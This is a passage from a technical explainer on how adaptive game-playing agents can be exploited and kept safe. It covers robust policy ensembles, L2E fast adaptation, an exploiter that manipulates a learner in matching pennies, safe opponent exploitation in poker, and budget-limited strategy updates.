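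The first term shrinks as the system plays, but the gap stays the same. Closing the gap can also require a very large number of policies. Liu and colleagues constructed an environment with only two states and two actions where any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4, with H being the number of steps per episode. With 20 steps, the developer would need more than a million policies to bring the gap below 1/4.

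The training method tries to close the gap with few policies. At each stage, it searches for a new policy and an attacker against which that policy does much better than any existing policy. The attacker doesn't have to be the most damaging possible, so the set also includes policies that do well under weak attacks. The table compares the method's average rewards with those of the best of three earlier methods, each of which deploys a single policy.

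| Robot | No attack: best single policy | No attack: five policies | Strongest attack: best single policy | Strongest attack: five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The gains were large for Walker2d, but the differences for Hopper and Halfcheetah under attack were smaller than the variation between episodes. The program usually identified the best policy for a fixed attacker within 800 episodes, and sets of up to three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods. Training took about twice as long.

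These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reweighting, because the five policies may have been better than the earlier ones even without it. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that switched on and off, periodically or at random. The adaptive system again earned more reward on average, but these attackers did not time their changes to mislead it.

According to the paper, an informed attacker should assume that the system will find its best policy, and look for an attack that makes even that policy do badly. The opponent who mixes X and Z in the example above does this. By the minimax theorem, the best such attack limits a perfect reweighter to the score that the best frozen mixture can guarantee.

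### Learning new behaviour in a few steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning is usually too slow to help during a match. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a starting policy to learn quickly. In each round, the policy plays a few games against an opponent and takes a gradient step, a small change to its weights that should raise its score. The starting weights are then adjusted so that the policy plays better *after* that step.

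The system also generates training opponents. Some exploit the updating process by learning to minimize the policy's return after it has adjusted to them. Others receive extra reward for playing differently from existing opponents. Wu and colleagues then allowed three gradient steps against each of five test opponents in Leduc hold'em. The table shows average returns.

| Opponent | L2E | Builds a model of the opponent, then best-responds | Three steps without prior training |
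|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Plays according to hand strength | 0.38 | −0.13 | −0.77 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Sees everyone's cards | −1.15 | −1.82 | −1.96 |

Three update steps were almost useless without preparation, but they were enough for L2E to beat three quite different players. MAML, an older general method for learning quickly, won much more than L2E from the random player (1.27) but lost to all the others.

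These opponents also had fixed strategies. Even the exploiters used in training kept the same strategy while the policy adjusted to them, so the policy never practised against an opponent that switched from one style to another.

Training a policy to adapt quickly may also make it less secure before it adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, L2E's starting policy settled near the equilibrium but not exactly on it. A policy that started exactly at the equilibrium took much longer to adapt to an opponent who always played rock.

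### Teaching a learner to lose

An opponent who knows that a system is learning can influence what it learns. Chang and Kaelbling demonstrated this in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players randomly choose heads or tails with equal probability.

The learner in their experiment gradually raised the probability of whichever action had been earning more. The researchers' exploiter wanted the coins to differ, and repeated the following cycle:

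1. Play mostly tails and accept some losses while the learner moves towards always playing tails.
2. Switch to heads at once, and win while the learner slowly gives up tails.
3. Once the learner has no bias left, do the same with heads and tails reversed.

In an idealized calculation, the exploiter gains 1/4 from each winning stage and loses 1/12 from each losing stage, for an average gain of 1/6 per round. In the experiment, the exploiter had to estimate the learner's policy and learning speed, and it gained about 0.08 per round over 100,000 rounds. A frozen policy that chose heads half the time would have lost nothing on average, so updating made the system worse in this game.

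More careful learners can have the same problem. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, built a poker program that starts from equilibrium frequencies and adjusts them as it observes its opponent. Its estimate of how often the opponent takes an action is

(N × equilibrium frequency + times observed) / (N + total observations).

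Suppose N is 100 and equilibrium players raise half the time in some situation. If the opponent never raises in its first 100 chances, the estimate of how often it raises falls from 50% to 25%. The program then plays a best response to its new model. An opponent who avoided raising on purpose can now start raising and profit because the model is wrong.

Ganzfried and Sandholm considered whether a program could exploit an opponent safely by risking only its past winnings. A program that has won $50 in 50 rounds could risk $1 in each of the next 50. But an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy might have lost that $50 by bad luck. If the program then departs from equilibrium because it was lucky, its expected result over the whole match can fall below the value of the game. From this they concluded that no program could exploit an opponent while guaranteeing the value.

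Ganzfried and Sandholm later overturned this conclusion in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their method, as Jeary and Turrini explain it, counts the opponent's mistakes instead of the money won. A mistake counts as a gift if it would lose value, on average, against some equilibrium policy. The program keeps a running total of these gifts and takes a risk only when the total covers the possible loss.

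Suppose rock-paper-scissors had an extra action, forfeit, that loses to everything else. An opponent who forfeits against the uniform policy loses 1 point whichever action the program draws, so the program can risk that point by playing paper in the next game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every action breaks even on average against the uniform policy, so the opponent never gives the program points it can safely risk. Even if the opponent plays rock a thousand times in a row, a program that must guarantee the value of the game cannot safely favour paper.

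### Testing a system that keeps changing

An exploitability test covers the policy that the developer tested. If the weights change afterwards, the old result may no longer apply.

Choosing among pre-trained policies causes the least difficulty. In a two-player zero-sum game, a mixture can't be more exploitable than its most exploitable member, so the developer can test each policy before release and know how exploitable the mixture could be under any weights. In the example above, no weights could bring the average below 0.1 against Z. Memory within a game is also manageable if test attackers can play full-length games and try to mislead the policy early on.

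The developer must test every retrained version again, including against attacks that earlier versions had learned to stop. A continual learner may produce thousands of versions, which depend on what its opponents do. The developer can test the learning rule by training an exploiter to manipulate it, as Chang and Kaelbling did. But finding no manipulation in 10,000 games doesn't rule out one that takes a million.

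### Putting a limit on the updates

A developer can instead check every update before the system uses it. Li and Huang's poker agent starts at an approximate equilibrium and works as follows:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each broad type of situation.
2. Treat a frequency as a mistake only when its confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
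3. Model the opponent as making the smallest mistake that fits the evidence.
4. Calculate a strategy for a game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p at each decision and plays freely the rest of the time.
5. Compute the exact exploitability of that strategy, and use it only if the result is within a fixed budget.

The last step keeps the new strategy's expected loss in every hand within the budget, even if the opponent has misled the agent and the model is completely wrong.

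The researchers set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand and ran 800-hand sessions against their 24 scripted opponents. They compared the agent with a simpler one that used the same model but chose at random before each hand whether to play an unrestricted best response or the equilibrium. The table shows gains above the value of the game near the end of the session.

| Strategy | Average gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Largest exploitability |
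|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Random choice between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Updating within a budget | 0.209 | 13 | 0.15 |

With the budget, the agent kept nearly all of the simpler method's gain, and its largest exploitability fell by more than 90%. Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that made obvious mistakes until the agent responded, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget.

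Caution makes the agent slow to exploit small mistakes. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations of that type of situation. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were spread thinly across the whole game, the agent found something to exploit in one within 800 hands, five within 2,400, and seven within 5,000.

The starting policy doesn't have to be an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the developer already has. For example, the rock-paper-scissors policy that plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors has a worst-case payoff of −0.3 per game. When an opponent plays rock, the policy earns 0.1 on average, which is 0.4 above its worst case. After two such games, the program has a surplus of 0.8. Always playing paper has a worst case of −1, which is 0.7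 lower than the original policy's, so the surplus is large enough for the program to try it for one game. Even if the opponent switches to scissors, the expected loss over the three games is 0.8, less than the 0.9 that the frozen policy could have lost.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also lets the agent's worst case fall below the original policy's by no more than a chosen amount. This limit applies to every strategy the agent plays, including those it tries only to gather information. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires the adapted strategy to be no more exploitable than the one it replaces.

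The main obstacle is calculating the worst case in large games. In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang's check took 0.003 seconds, while calculating each new strategy took 6.6 seconds. Nobody can run that check exactly in StarCraft or Go, and training an attacker against every update would give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) aims to extend the approach to larger games by limiting exploitability while the program searches for its next move.

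A budget also protects the system only in the game the developer modelled. If the well is added to rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy would still pass a check based on the old rules, with an exploitability of zero, but an opponent who played the well would win an average of a third of a point per game.
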